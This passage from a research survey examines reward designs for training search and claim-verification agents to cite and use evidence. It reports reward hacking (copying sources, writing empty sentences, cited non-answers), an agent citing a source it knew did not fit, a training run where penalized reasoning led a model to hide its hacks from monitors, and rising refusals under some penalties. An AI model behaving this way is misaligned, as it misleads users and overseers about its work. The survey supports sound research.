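After outcome-only training, the agent's correct answers had less support than before. The differences are modest, and the scoring method also supplied the reward in the full version, which could favor that version. That can't explain why the outcome-only agent fell below its starting point, since it had not trained on this score before or during outcome-only training. The outcome-only agent also made fewer tool calls as training continued, while the agent with the full reward made more after an initial drop. These results are fairly good evidence that an outcome-only reward can teach an agent to take shortcuts. Even with the full reward, the agent established only about half of the chain on questions it answered correctly.

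The researchers checked the judge by hand on ten rollouts, all from the agent before reinforcement learning. The judge was right on 97.7% of decisions about naming and 95.1% of decisions about support. One of the showcase answers from the fully trained agent suggests that later rollouts are worth checking too. The question described a spy who blew their cover to a group of foreign officers. The agent noted in its reasoning that its source described a former acquaintance instead, then added "but we can cite that" and cited the source in its final answer.

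### Scoring the citations in long answers

A report with dozens of statements needs a score for each citation. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write such reports. Its main reward comes from a judge that grades the report against criteria specific to the question, and a smaller reward covers the citations:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 of the statements + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that exist

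The judge gives every cited statement two scores. Support is 1 if the cited text fully supports the statement, 0.5 if it does so in part and 0 if it doesn't. Relevance is 1 or 0. The F1 for the statement is

F1 = 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance)

and it is 0 if both scores are 0. An uncited statement gets a relevance of 1, with a support score of 1 if the judge thinks it needs no citation and 0 if it does need one.

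The table shows how the reward for a two-statement answer changes with the citation for the second statement. The first statement, that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, has a sound citation. The second is that she died in London. The table assumes that an invented identifier earns nothing for support or relevance.

| Citation for the second statement | Average F1 | Identifiers that exist | Citation reward |
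|---|---|---|---|
| Text that gives London | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Text that gives only Chester Square, judged partial support | 0.83 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.50 | 100% | 0.70 |
| None | 0.50 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Invented identifier | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

This reward distinguishes fabricated citations from irrelevant ones, whereas Veri-R1's overlap score treats them alike. However, an irrelevant citation scores no lower than a missing one. If no statement in the answer has a good citation, irrelevant citations earn 0.4 and omitting them all earns 0, so the reward for individual citations can favor irrelevant citations over none.

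Over the whole of reinforcement learning, citation precision on a set of questions about scientific literature rose from 65.3% to 90.5%, and recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. The benchmark used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge, while training used GPT-4.1-mini, so the agent wasn't simply learning the preferences of the judge that tested it.

It is less clear how much of this came from the citation reward. Shao, Asai and colleagues continued training from the same step-650 checkpoint to step 1,300, once with the reward and once without it. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the scientific questions, where the overall score includes citation quality, the scores were 86.4 with it and 86.7 without it. But both agents had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison tests only whether keeping the reward after that point helped.

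The main run suggests that citations eventually get worse without the reward. The researchers switched the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350, after citations got worse, and kept it on until training ended at step 4,000. An agent may keep citing well for several hundred steps without the reward but get worse over thousands, though the main run had no parallel run to confirm this.

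DR Tulu also gives a reason to distrust scores from the training judge. An agent that skipped the initial stage of imitating example reports earned higher training rewards than the standard version but did much worse on the benchmarks. The researchers suggest several causes, including that the training and test criteria differed and that the agent had learned what GPT-4.1-mini scores highly.

### Credit for individual steps

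All the rewards described so far give a whole rollout one total score, so training treats its sound and unsound steps alike. *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* (Gui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduces FaithRL, which instead has a verifier compare each reasoning step with the gold evidence.

The method first computes the rollout's advantage as usual. If it is positive, supported steps get full credit and unsupported steps get none. If it is negative, unsupported steps get the full penalty and supported steps get none. An agent that correctly identifies Mary Shelley but then invents a death in Rome would be penalized only for the invention. If it instead recalled London without using the evidence, it would get credit only for the identification. A softer setting gives the other steps part of the credit or penalty, but Gui and colleagues got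 the best results when those steps received none.

FaithRL also changes the outcome reward. The model receives a set of documents, which may lack a necessary piece of evidence, and can answer "I don't know". This resembles a claim verifier's NEI verdict. The reward depends on how the model performed before training:

- a correct answer, or a correct "I don't know", earns the model's original rate of wrong answers;
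- an unnecessary "I don't know" earns 0;
- any other answer loses the model's original rate of correct responses.

For example, Qwen2.5-7B originally responded correctly to 59.2% of the test questions in MuSiQue, some of which are unanswerable, and gave a wrong answer to 16.3%. With those rates, a correct answer would earn 0.163 and a wrong one would lose 0.592. If the model knew that a question was answerable, it would gain by answering only when its chance of being right exceeded 0.592 ÷ (0.592 + 0.163), or about 78%. A stronger model faces a higher threshold because its correct answers earn less and its wrong answers lose more.

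The table shows Qwen's average results on three question sets. Wrong answers include any answer to a question whose evidence is missing.

| Training | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO with an outcome-only reward | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| New outcome reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Step-level credit only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both (FaithRL) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

FaithRL halved Qwen's wrong answers but didn't make it more accurate than plain GRPO did. With Llama3.1-8B, it raised correct responses from 80.7% to 84.3% and reduced wrong answers from 16.1% to 9.8%. The new outcome reward accounts for most of Qwen's reduction in wrong answers. Step-level credit alone lowered accuracy by 5 points and seems useful mainly when combined with that reward.

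FaithRL had a larger effect on the reasoning text. The share of Qwen's steps that the evidence supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while plain GRPO produced no meaningful improvement. Since FaithRL rewards this kind of support directly, the increase mainly shows that the training signal worked. On mathematics problems outside the training data, a language model compared the steps with reference solutions, and the share it accepted rose by only 6.5 percentage points.

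FaithRL depends on complete gold evidence even more than Veri-R1 does. Its theory assumes that each question has one minimal set of evidence, that a rollout using all of that set will be correct, and that a rollout using no other evidence won't give a wrong answer. Gui and colleagues found that the assumptions about answers held more than 80% of the time on MuSiQue. On the open web, a step could rely on a good page that the annotators never saw, and the step would get no credit under FaithRL.

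### When reasoning and verdict disagree

Even if every step is sound, the verdict may not match the conclusion. Niu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *IVT-Guard*, reward agreement between the two in a different task, detecting whether an image, video or text is AI-generated. The model writes its reasoning and then answers "real" or "fake". A small Qwen judge reads the reasoning with the answer removed and predicts "real", "fake" or "uncertain". The reward is

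reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × consistency

Consistency is 1 only if the judge's reading, the model's verdict and the truth all agree. It is −1 if the reasoning points to the truth but the verdict is wrong, −0.5 if the verdict is correct but the reasoning points the other way, and 0 in all other cases. For a well-formed response, the totals are:

| Judge's reading of the reasoning | Model's verdict | Reward |
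|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.2 |
| Uncertain | Correct | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 |
| Wrong or uncertain | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −0.1 |

Veri-R1's reward can be higher for a verdict that contradicts the reasoning than for one that follows from it. IVT-Guard's rule would reduce this problem in claim verification but not remove it. If a verifier misread Shelley-8 as giving Paris, SUPPORT would still receive 0.9 despite contradicting that reading, while REFUTE would receive only 0.1. The consistency term matters more when every rollout in a group has the right verdict, because GRPO then favors those whose reasoning leads to it. When the verdict is correct, vague reasoning also receives a slightly higher reward than reasoning that clearly contradicts the verdict.

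The gains were small. On unfamiliar generators, the consistency reward raised accuracy over plain GRPO from the same starting model from 92.00% to 93.48% for images, from 81.88% to 82.80% for video and from 97.87% to 98.00% for text. These figures don't measure whether the reasoning agreed with the verdict more often, which is what the reward targeted. The judge reads only the reasoning, so an invented flaw in an image can score as well as a real one.

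### What the written reasoning can't reveal

A judge that reads the reasoning still can't rule out post-rationalization. Suppose an agent chooses London from memory, then retrieves Shelley-8 and writes, "Shelley-8 says she died in London, so the answer is London." This response passes VERITAS's reading and answer checks, meets the requirement about Shelley's death, earns full marks for its citation and counts as a supported step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning steps may not reveal what caused a model's output.

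Training against a judge can make an agent's written thoughts less informative about whether it used the page it retrieved. Before training, a thought that ignores the page is some sign that the agent didn't use it. After training, the agent has learned to mention the page, but it could do so either by relying on the page more or by describing it better, and both would raise the judge's score. Changes in behavior, such as the additional searches by Zhang and colleagues' agent, are somewhat better evidence, but an agent can search more and still answer from memory.

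Separating the two explanations requires a causal test. Among these experiments, FaithRL's comes closest, because some of its test questions lack a document that the answer depends on. A model that answers such a question from memory is marked wrong even if its answer is true, so FaithRL's lower rate of wrong answers suggests that the model relied more on the documents. But that rate also includes ordinary mistakes on answerable questions, and the outcome reward directly taught the model to say "I don't know" more readily.

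## How policies exploit the evidence reward itself

A reward for evidence is also a proxy, and a policy can raise it without using evidence better, for example by padding its citation list. In experiments on longer answers, policies have also copied their sources, written almost nothing, and cited good passages without answering the question. Blocking one of these exploits has often led to another.

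### Why a support check favors copying

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write multi-sentence answers from retrieved passages. A small checking model estimated the probability that the passages supported each sentence, and the reward was the share of sentences with a probability of at least 50%.

A sentence copied from a passage is very unlikely to fail this check. Suppose the question is "In which city did the author of *Frankenstein* die?" A model that writes "Mary Shelley, who wrote *Frankenstein*, died in London" has to combine two passages and may misread one of them. Copying Shelley-8 avoids that risk, but that sentence doesn't establish who wrote the novel.

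Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more that match the passages exactly. Before training, the sentences that models wrote themselves lacked support 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the question set. This isn't just a quirk of the checker, because human labels on another collection of answers show a similar gap, 12.2% against 1.9%. The reward therefore depends on how much the model copies:

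reward = support rate of own sentences + share copied × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences)

Suppose the passages support 90% of the sentences a model writes itself and 98% of the sentences it copies. The model can then raise its average reward from 0.90 to 0.98 by copying everything instead of nothing, without getting any better at writing supported sentences.

### Defenses that moved the exploit

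The table shows the results when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. Empty sentences are those the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The author of *Frankenstein* died in a city." Exact match measures how many of the reference answers appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
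|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with drift and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With GRPO alone, the reward came close to its maximum, but the answers shrank to about one sentence, mostly copied, and lost much of their content. Adding GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model kept copying at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote more empty sentences.

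The copy penalty was a reasonable direct fix to try. Pham and colleagues set it equal to the measured gap in support between copied and original sentences, so that copying would bring no advantage. Copying fell, but the model then declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. Under the penalty, empty sentences were the safest thing to write because they aren't copied and the checker can't easily reject them.

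Training with DPO, a method that uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, raised the share of copied words to 53.4%. The share rose to 44.9% even when the two answers in each pair copied about equally, so preferring better-supported answers was enough to make the model copy more from its sources.

GRPO makes copying harder to remove because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In samples from the untrained models, among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would reinforce 72.0% of the copied ones, 75.5% of the supported ones that the model wrote itself, and 58.8% of the empty ones.

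### Credit for sentences the model wrote itself

Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if the model didn't copy it, the question alone doesn't support it, and the passages do. A sentence that fails any of these tests gets 0. For the rest, the credit depends on p, the checker's probability of support:

credit = 1 − ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

The reward is 0 when the checker's probability is 50%, about 0.58 at 75% and 1 at 100%, so the model gets a higher reward by writing sentences the checker is surer about.

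The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers. Suppose a group has two answers. The first contains a supported sentence the model wrote itself, a copied sentence and an empty one, and the second is a single unsupported sentence. The ordinary support reward gives the first answer 1 and the second 0, so GRPO reinforces all three sentences in the first answer equally. If the supported sentence earns full credit, the sentence-level advantages are +1.73 for that sentence and −0.58 for each of the other three.

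Pham and colleagues tested four models on five question sets. At the median, training cut the share of a model's own sentences that lacked support by 38% and raised the number of supported sentences of its own per answer by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals all fell below the untrained model's level in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The judge that measured the errors was not used in training. In a sample from one Llama model, human annotators found that 24.8% of sentences were unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training.

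The error rate alone would have been misleading, because a model can lower it by writing fewer risky sentences. On the smaller Qwen model, the ordinary support reward with the drift penalty brought the rate down to 3.1%, compared with 5.4% for the new method, but the model trained this way refused 44% of the questions.

Scoring sentences separately wasn't enough to prevent copying. A version that did this but dropped the tests for copying and emptiness copied more than the untrained model in every combination. With the tests but only one advantage per answer, Qwen3.5-9B copied less than before training, though its own sentences were less reliable on four of the five question sets. Each baseline had only one training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

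The copying test only matches strings, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. Close paraphrasing is an obvious next exploit, but it didn't appear in these experiments. Sentences just below the copying threshold became rarer after training, and near-copies declined in 17 of the 20 combinations. Policies might still learn the exploit with longer training.

Claim verification needs this remedy only for the rationale, which should explain how the evidence supports or refutes the claim. For example, readers must combine Frankenstein-1 and Shelley-8 to infer that the author of *Frankenstein* died in London, so a rationale that only copies those two sentences leaves out the inference. The cited evidence should be the source's exact words, and Pham and colleagues accept that the ordinary reward already works when the aim is verbatim quotation.

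The method could also discourage correct NEI verdicts. After training, Qwen3.5-9B refused 0.2% of questions, down from 4.9%, and the models answered some questions that the passages couldn't settle. A rationale for NEI has to be something like "No page gives Shelley's place of death," and a checker looking for support in the passages may well reject it. This would offset some of the incentive to answer NEI that Veri-R1's gate creates, but there is no reason to expect the two to balance.

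### How one term dominates a sum

Even a valid support reward can cause trouble when it is added to a reward that is harder to earn. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on the sum of a correctness score and a citation score. In one case, the retrieved evidence gives the answer as "Rob Davies". The model's response cites the relevant document and fluently describes the Department of Trade and Industry, but never names Davies.

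A response that doesn't give the correct answer scores 0 + 1 = 1 if its citations earn full marks. A correct answer with no citations scores 1 + 0 = 1, so GRPO gives both the same advantage within a group. Early in training, the policy finds a relevant document more often than it extracts the right name. In a group where no response names Davies, only the citations affect the advantages. Cited non-answers become more common, so later groups contain fewer correct answers to reinforce.

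The effect was clearest in mathematics, where a correct answer, the right format and staying within a length limit each earned one point. A short, well-formatted wrong answer therefore earned 2 of the 3 points. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B's average score on three sets of test problems had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5%.

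GRPO caused part of the problem. With PPO and the same fixed weights, average accuracy was 54.3%, almost the same as before training. With GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward before combining them, it was 52.5%. Training a claim verifier on a fixed weighted sum of rewards may therefore be riskier with GRPO than with other methods.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, recalculates the weights during training. It multiplies three signals for each term and divides the result by the total for all terms, so that a term gets more weight when it

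- scores below the average of all the terms,
- varies a lot relative to its own average, or
- has stopped improving or is getting worse.

The signal for low scores is ln(1 + e^x), where x is a constant times the amount by which a term's average falls below the average of all terms. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, the constant was 10. If correctness averages 0.2, citations average 0.7, and the other two signals are the same for both terms, the weights are about 1.94 for correctness and 0.06 for citations. The response that never names Davies now earns 0.06, and a correct answer without citations earns 1.94.

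These weights block the first exploit by temporarily making the reward close to outcome-only. If the policy stops citing, the citation average falls and the weight on citations rises again, so the method relies on the policy relearning to cite. The table gives the results for questions with citations.

| Model and question set | Measure | Before training | Fixed weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
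| Qwen3-4B, ASQA | Correctness | 52.1 | 58.8 | 63.9 |
| | Citations | 57.9 | 82.8 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ELI5 | Correctness | 22.2 | 18.0 | 23.5 |
| | Citations | 39.0 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | Correctness | 45.8 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
| | Citations | 54.7 | 90.3 | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | Correctness | 21.7 | 14.8 | 65.3 |
| | Citations | 38.9 | 71.7 | 77.0 |

With fixed weights, correctness fell only on ELI5. On ASQA, correctness and citations both improved, so adding the two scores doesn't always improve one at the expense of the other. The ELI5 test had only 200 questions and the results come from single runs, so Qwen's drop of about four points could be due to chance.

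Llama's jump in correctness on ELI5 from 21.7 to 65.3 is harder to believe, because a language inference model measures correctness on that set and training appears to have used the same measure as its reward. Giving a term more weight also increases the reward for exploiting it. An independent grader would show whether the answers improved that much. A simpler rule, which only favors whichever term scores lower, came close to the adaptive method for Qwen, with an overall score of 57.6 against 59.1. For Llama it fell well short, with 66.1 against 75.6.

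In claim verification, the easy term is probably the verdict, so adaptive weights would favor the evidence. That is desirable if the evidence score is reliable, but a score can also stay low because it measures badly. ProFact's trained models average about 0.46 on questions, 0.30 on questions with answers and 0.70 on verdicts. If the other signals were equal and the constant were 5, the weights would be about 0.98, 1.63 and 0.38, so matching the annotators' wording would count more than four times as much as the verdict. Human annotators match each other even less well, so the policy could spend the rest of training trying to reach a score that sound work doesn't reach.

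### Penalizing what the reasoning admits

Rewards based on a model's written reasoning can change that reasoning without changing what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google ran into this by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached a model's written reasoning. The measurements come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google reported them in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in a series of forum posts, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

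Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the reward no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

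If those solution features track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled during the run, while hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. The vocabulary would then have dropped mostly because the model wrote less about each hack. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought hacking was becoming less common.

Penalizing the hack seems to work better. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a coding testbed in which a program can detect hacking directly and subtract a fixed penalty. With larger penalties, hacking by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 38% to 15% on one outside test and from 14% to 3% on another, and performance on the real task kept improving during training. This approach requires detecting the hack, which in claim verification is easy when the policy cites an identifier that doesn't exist or that it never retrieved, and hard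 when it settles on the verdict before reading.

A policy can avoid Google's penalty on admissions by leaving admissions out. To earn a reward for support by evidence, it has to write something that agrees with a passage it can't change, unless the reward formula lets short or empty answers score well, as the one in the copying experiments did.

The two overlap where a reward treats an honest remark as an unsupported step. Suppose a verifier writes, "I already know that Shelley died in London, so I only need a page that says so." FaithRL's verifier would probably find no evidence for the first half of that sentence, and in a rollout with a negative advantage the step would take the full penalty. Writing "Shelley-8 gives London" instead would avoid the full penalty. A policy can therefore earn more reward by leaving out the remark that reveals post-rationalization, while still deciding from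 memory. Nobody has measured how often this happens in a claim verifier.

Such remarks are some of the most useful evidence about trained agents. The search agent that wrote "but we can cite that" about a source that didn't fit would have been harder to catch if training had taught it to leave such remarks out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. A safer design would apply evidence rewards only to the final rationale and citations, not to the working notes. The drawback is that VERITAS's reading check and FaithRL's credit for single steps both need to score the notes. Training could still affect the notes indirectly, because the same model writes the notes and the final rationale.

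### Which exploits each remedy leaves

The table compares adaptive weights and credit for original wording with the two kinds of gate and with VERITAS's delayed reward.

| Remedy | Exploit it blocks | Exploit it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on verdict points (Veri-R1) | A correct SUPPORT or REFUTE verdict with no gold evidence | Padding, and answering NEI when evidence is hard to find |
| Gate on evidence points (Citation-aware Rubric Rewards) | Well-cited responses that get the answer wrong | A correct answer with no support, which still earns 0.7 |
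| Adaptive weights | Neglect of a term that is harder to earn | Gaming of whichever term scores lowest |
| Delayed faithfulness reward (VERITAS) | Satisfying the judge before learning to answer | Satisfying the judge later in training |
| Credit for original wording | Copied and empty sentences | Close paraphrase, and answers where the model should decline |

Because their gates differ, Veri-R1 would still reward the citations in a response like the one that never names Rob Davies, while Citation-aware Rubric Rewards would give them no points. But withholding those points also removes partial credit that could help a weak policy learn.

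Delaying the faithfulness reward is the least complete of these remedies, because the final reward formula is the same as without the delay. The delay can help a policy reach a better starting point before the judge's scores affect training. But if writing to suit the judge is still the easiest way to gain reward, the policy should learn to do so with more training. Adaptive weights have a similar limitation, because they can't correct a flawed evidence score.

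For a verifier that searches a closed collection, the best of these options seems to be gating the verdict points and penalizing surplus citations more heavily, since a program can check both without a judge reading the reasoning. Credit for original wording could then apply only to the rationale, with an exception for statements that evidence is missing. None of the experiments tested this combination, and it might also be exploitable.

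Researchers can also add penalties as they discover exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this during training for counseling and creative writing. Compared with using the original reward model alone, training lasted longer before the responses got worse, and their final quality was higher. Retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviors did not prevent hacking. Penalties can address only exploits that have already appeared, so researchers need some measurement outside the reward to find them. In the copying experiment, for example, the reward alone would not have revealed the exploit.

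## Tests of whether the cited evidence drives the answer

Researchers can test whether a model uses its evidence by changing only the evidence, or only the way the prompt describes it. They then check how the output changes. If they change London to Paris in Shelley-8, a model that relies on the passage should stop answering SUPPORT on the *Frankenstein* claim, while one that answers from memory may keep its verdict and cite the edited sentence.

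Most of these tests make the model always choose its most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time and any difference between the two runs comes from the edit. The answer should be affected by a changed fact but not by an irrelevant detail.

### Swapping reliability labels

Some fact-checking systems attach a reliability label to each source, often based on a media-rating service. Su and colleagues argue that the text of the evidence should decide the verdict, while the labels should affect only the model's confidence and its decision to ask for more evidence. Labels can be wrong or out of date, and an attacker might change them. TrustSwap tests whether models keep to this division:

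1. The model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with a text, a web domain and a label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. It returns a verdict and a confidence level, and indicates whether it needs more evidence.
2. A program turns every HIGH label into LOW and every LOW label into HIGH, leaving the texts and domains alone.
3. The model answers again.
4. The flip rate is the share of claims on which the verdict changed, counting only claims where the model's confidence was at least 0.7 in one of the two runs.

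For example, one claim is that the US immigration agency ICE removed thousands of gang members, and two items from the agency's website list the numbers 5,396 and 5,872. With both items labelled HIGH, a trained Qwen3-4B model output SUPPORT with a confidence of 0.95. With both labelled LOW, it output NEI with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the training run, and a request for more evidence. By Su and colleagues' standard, the lower confidence and the request were right but the new verdict was wrong.

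TrustSwap covers 1,584 claims from *AVeriTeC*, SciFact and CONFACT (claims whose sources often conflict). The main setting uses 984 *AVeriTeC* claims and a prompt that explains the labels but gives no advice on how to use them. The table separates reversals (switches between SUPPORT and REFUTE) from changes to or from NEI.

| Model | Flip rate | Reversals | Changes to or from NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
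| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% |

Whether a change to NEI is an error depends on how people use the system. If it passes doubtful claims to human fact-checkers, NEI may be a sensible answer when all the sources have poor ratings. Reversals between SUPPORT and REFUTE are harder to defend. One claim was that people did not practice social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. Raising the label on a Facebook source from LOW to HIGH changed the verdict from SUPPORT to REFUTE, with a confidence of 0.95 both times. REFUTE was correct, but the model chose it because the label had changed.

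Su and colleagues argue that weighing sources by reliability can't explain most reversals. In the trained 4B model, 74% of reversals occurred on claims with at least one HIGH source and no LOW ones, where the swap lowers all the HIGH sources together. But their conclusion is too strong, because such claims may also have MEDIUM sources. After the swap, the MEDIUM sources rank above those that were HIGH, so a model that weighs sources by reliability could reasonably change its verdict.

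Prompting the model not to let the labels change its verdict raised the flip rate in 14 of 15 comparisons. The prompt also advised it not to commit to a verdict on low-trust evidence alone, which probably explains why most of the extra flips in the trained 4B model involved NEI (not enough information).

### What training did to the flip rate

GRPO training raised Qwen3-8B's flip rate from 10.5% to 15.0%, while its accuracy changed little, from 67.0% to 65.1%. The flip rate rose in all five training runs for each of the six combinations of dataset and prompt. But the whole increase came from changes involving "not enough information" (NEI), and reversals became rarer. Training therefore made the model worse if changes to NEI count as errors, but better if only reversals do. The model also answered NEI on 26% of claims overall, up from 16% before training, so training may simply have made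 it more likely to choose NEI in doubtful cases.

Su and colleagues conclude that an outcome reward alone doesn't protect against this shortcut, but their reward also included a half-weight term for cited evidence. They didn't train a version without that term, so its effect on the flip rate is unknown.

The training data may have contributed. Among the 311 training claims, every claim with a LOW source was refuted, and every supported or NEI claim had only HIGH sources. A policy could therefore have earned reward by treating a LOW label as a sign that the claim was false. Learning this should have led it to change more SUPPORT verdicts to REFUTE when the labels were lowered. But these reversals fell at 8B, so the correlation is at most part of the explanation.

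Veri-R1 had the highest flip rate in the main setting, and its rate reached 50.0% in another setting. These results are weak evidence about the effect of Veri-R1's training, because Su and colleagues didn't test the original Qwen2.5-3B model that Veri-R1 was trained from. They also used their own prompt instead of the search procedure that Veri-R1 learned.

The proposed remedy, trust-swap augmentation, adds a copy of each training claim with the labels swapped and the gold verdict unchanged. GRPO compares the rollouts for each copy separately, so the correct verdict earns a higher reward with either set of labels. The copies also weaken the link between LOW labels and refuted claims. At 4B, the augmentation lowered the flip rate in the main setting from 8.9% to 7.8% without reducing accuracy, and clearly reduced it in four of the six settings. It also helped when a program removed all the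 labels, a change that wasn't in the training data.

The improvement came from fewer changes to or from NEI, while reversals stayed at 1.9%. The augmentation also had little effect on the claims that flipped most often. Of the 29 claims that flipped in at least four of the five ordinary training runs, 23 still flipped in all three augmented runs.

The remedy had no detectable effect at 8B. The flip rate went from 15.0% to 14.7%, with an uncertainty range from a 2.2-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. Reversals increased slightly. The larger model needed a quarter of the learning rate to train stably, which may have weakened the signal from the swapped copies, but nobody has tested this explanation.

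Changing the reward worked less well than changing the data. One reward added a bonus when the verdicts on both copies were correct and a penalty when they differed, but without the augmentation it didn't lower the flip rate in the main setting. Two other rewards, which encouraged the model to use the labels properly, looked promising in pilots with a single training run, but the benefit disappeared over five runs. The same could happen to some of the smaller effects in single-run experiments on evidence rewards.

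A low flip rate doesn't show that a model uses its evidence, because a model that ignored the texts and labels and answered from memory would never change its verdict.

### Planting the answer's words in another passage

The planting test checks citations instead of verdicts. Wallat and colleagues designed it on the principle that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change what a model cites if the answer stays the same. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* describes a controlled reproduction with Qwen2.5-7B:

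1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
3. The model answers again, with the passage it originally cited still available.
4. The program finds the matching sentence in the new answer and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

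The model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The program then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article on Ledger was still there.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents with citations. They altered a document and checked whether the model cited it. The model did so in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. They took these citations as signs of post-rationalization.

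*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* adds a control that repeats the test without the planted words:

effect of planting = citation rate with the words − citation rate without them

The control measures how often the model cites the passage without the planted words. If the model retrieved the passage but didn't originally cite it, this rate is zero, because removing the words restores the original prompt. The control matters more when the answer already cites the passage for another sentence. If any citation in the new answer counts, the model cited such passages 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, because the test had selected passages that were already cited. The high rate after planting therefore doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations.

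The table shows the effect of planting words in passages that the model retrieved but did not cite. All three search agents started from Qwen2.5-7B and were trained with reinforcement learning. Their rewards depend on the final answer, and R-Search's also depends on steps of the search, but none depends on the citations.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
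| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on answers evidently didn't fix the citations. The only statistically significant difference from the base model was R-Search's increase of 3.0 points on RAGTruth. But the test could reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points or more, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed. On Natural Questions, a fall of about 7 points would have halved the base model's rate.

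The agents also worked under unfamiliar conditions, since the researchers supplied the passages and didn't let them search. An agent might cite differently when it chooses its own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, so the two models' rates come from somewhat different sets of questions.

A citation that moves shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have taken Ledger's name from the article and then picked a citation carelessly. VERITAS's checks on written reasoning wouldn't settle whether it did, since an agent can describe its reading accurately and still cite the wrong passage. A more charitable explanation for the moved citations is that the prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the altered passage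 contained some of the answer's words after planting. The researchers didn't check by hand how often this explanation applied.

One proposal is to turn the test into a training penalty. During PPO or GRPO, a program would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again and lower the reward if the citation moved to that passage. The penalty would need neither a judge model nor gold evidence, but it would require an extra run of the model each time. Nobody has tested it. A policy could avoid the penalty by always citing the first passage, so it would have to be combined with a check that the cited passage supports the statement.

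### Replacing a fact with a false one

Abbas and colleagues look at where the answer came from by changing the fact itself:

1. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages but not in the question.
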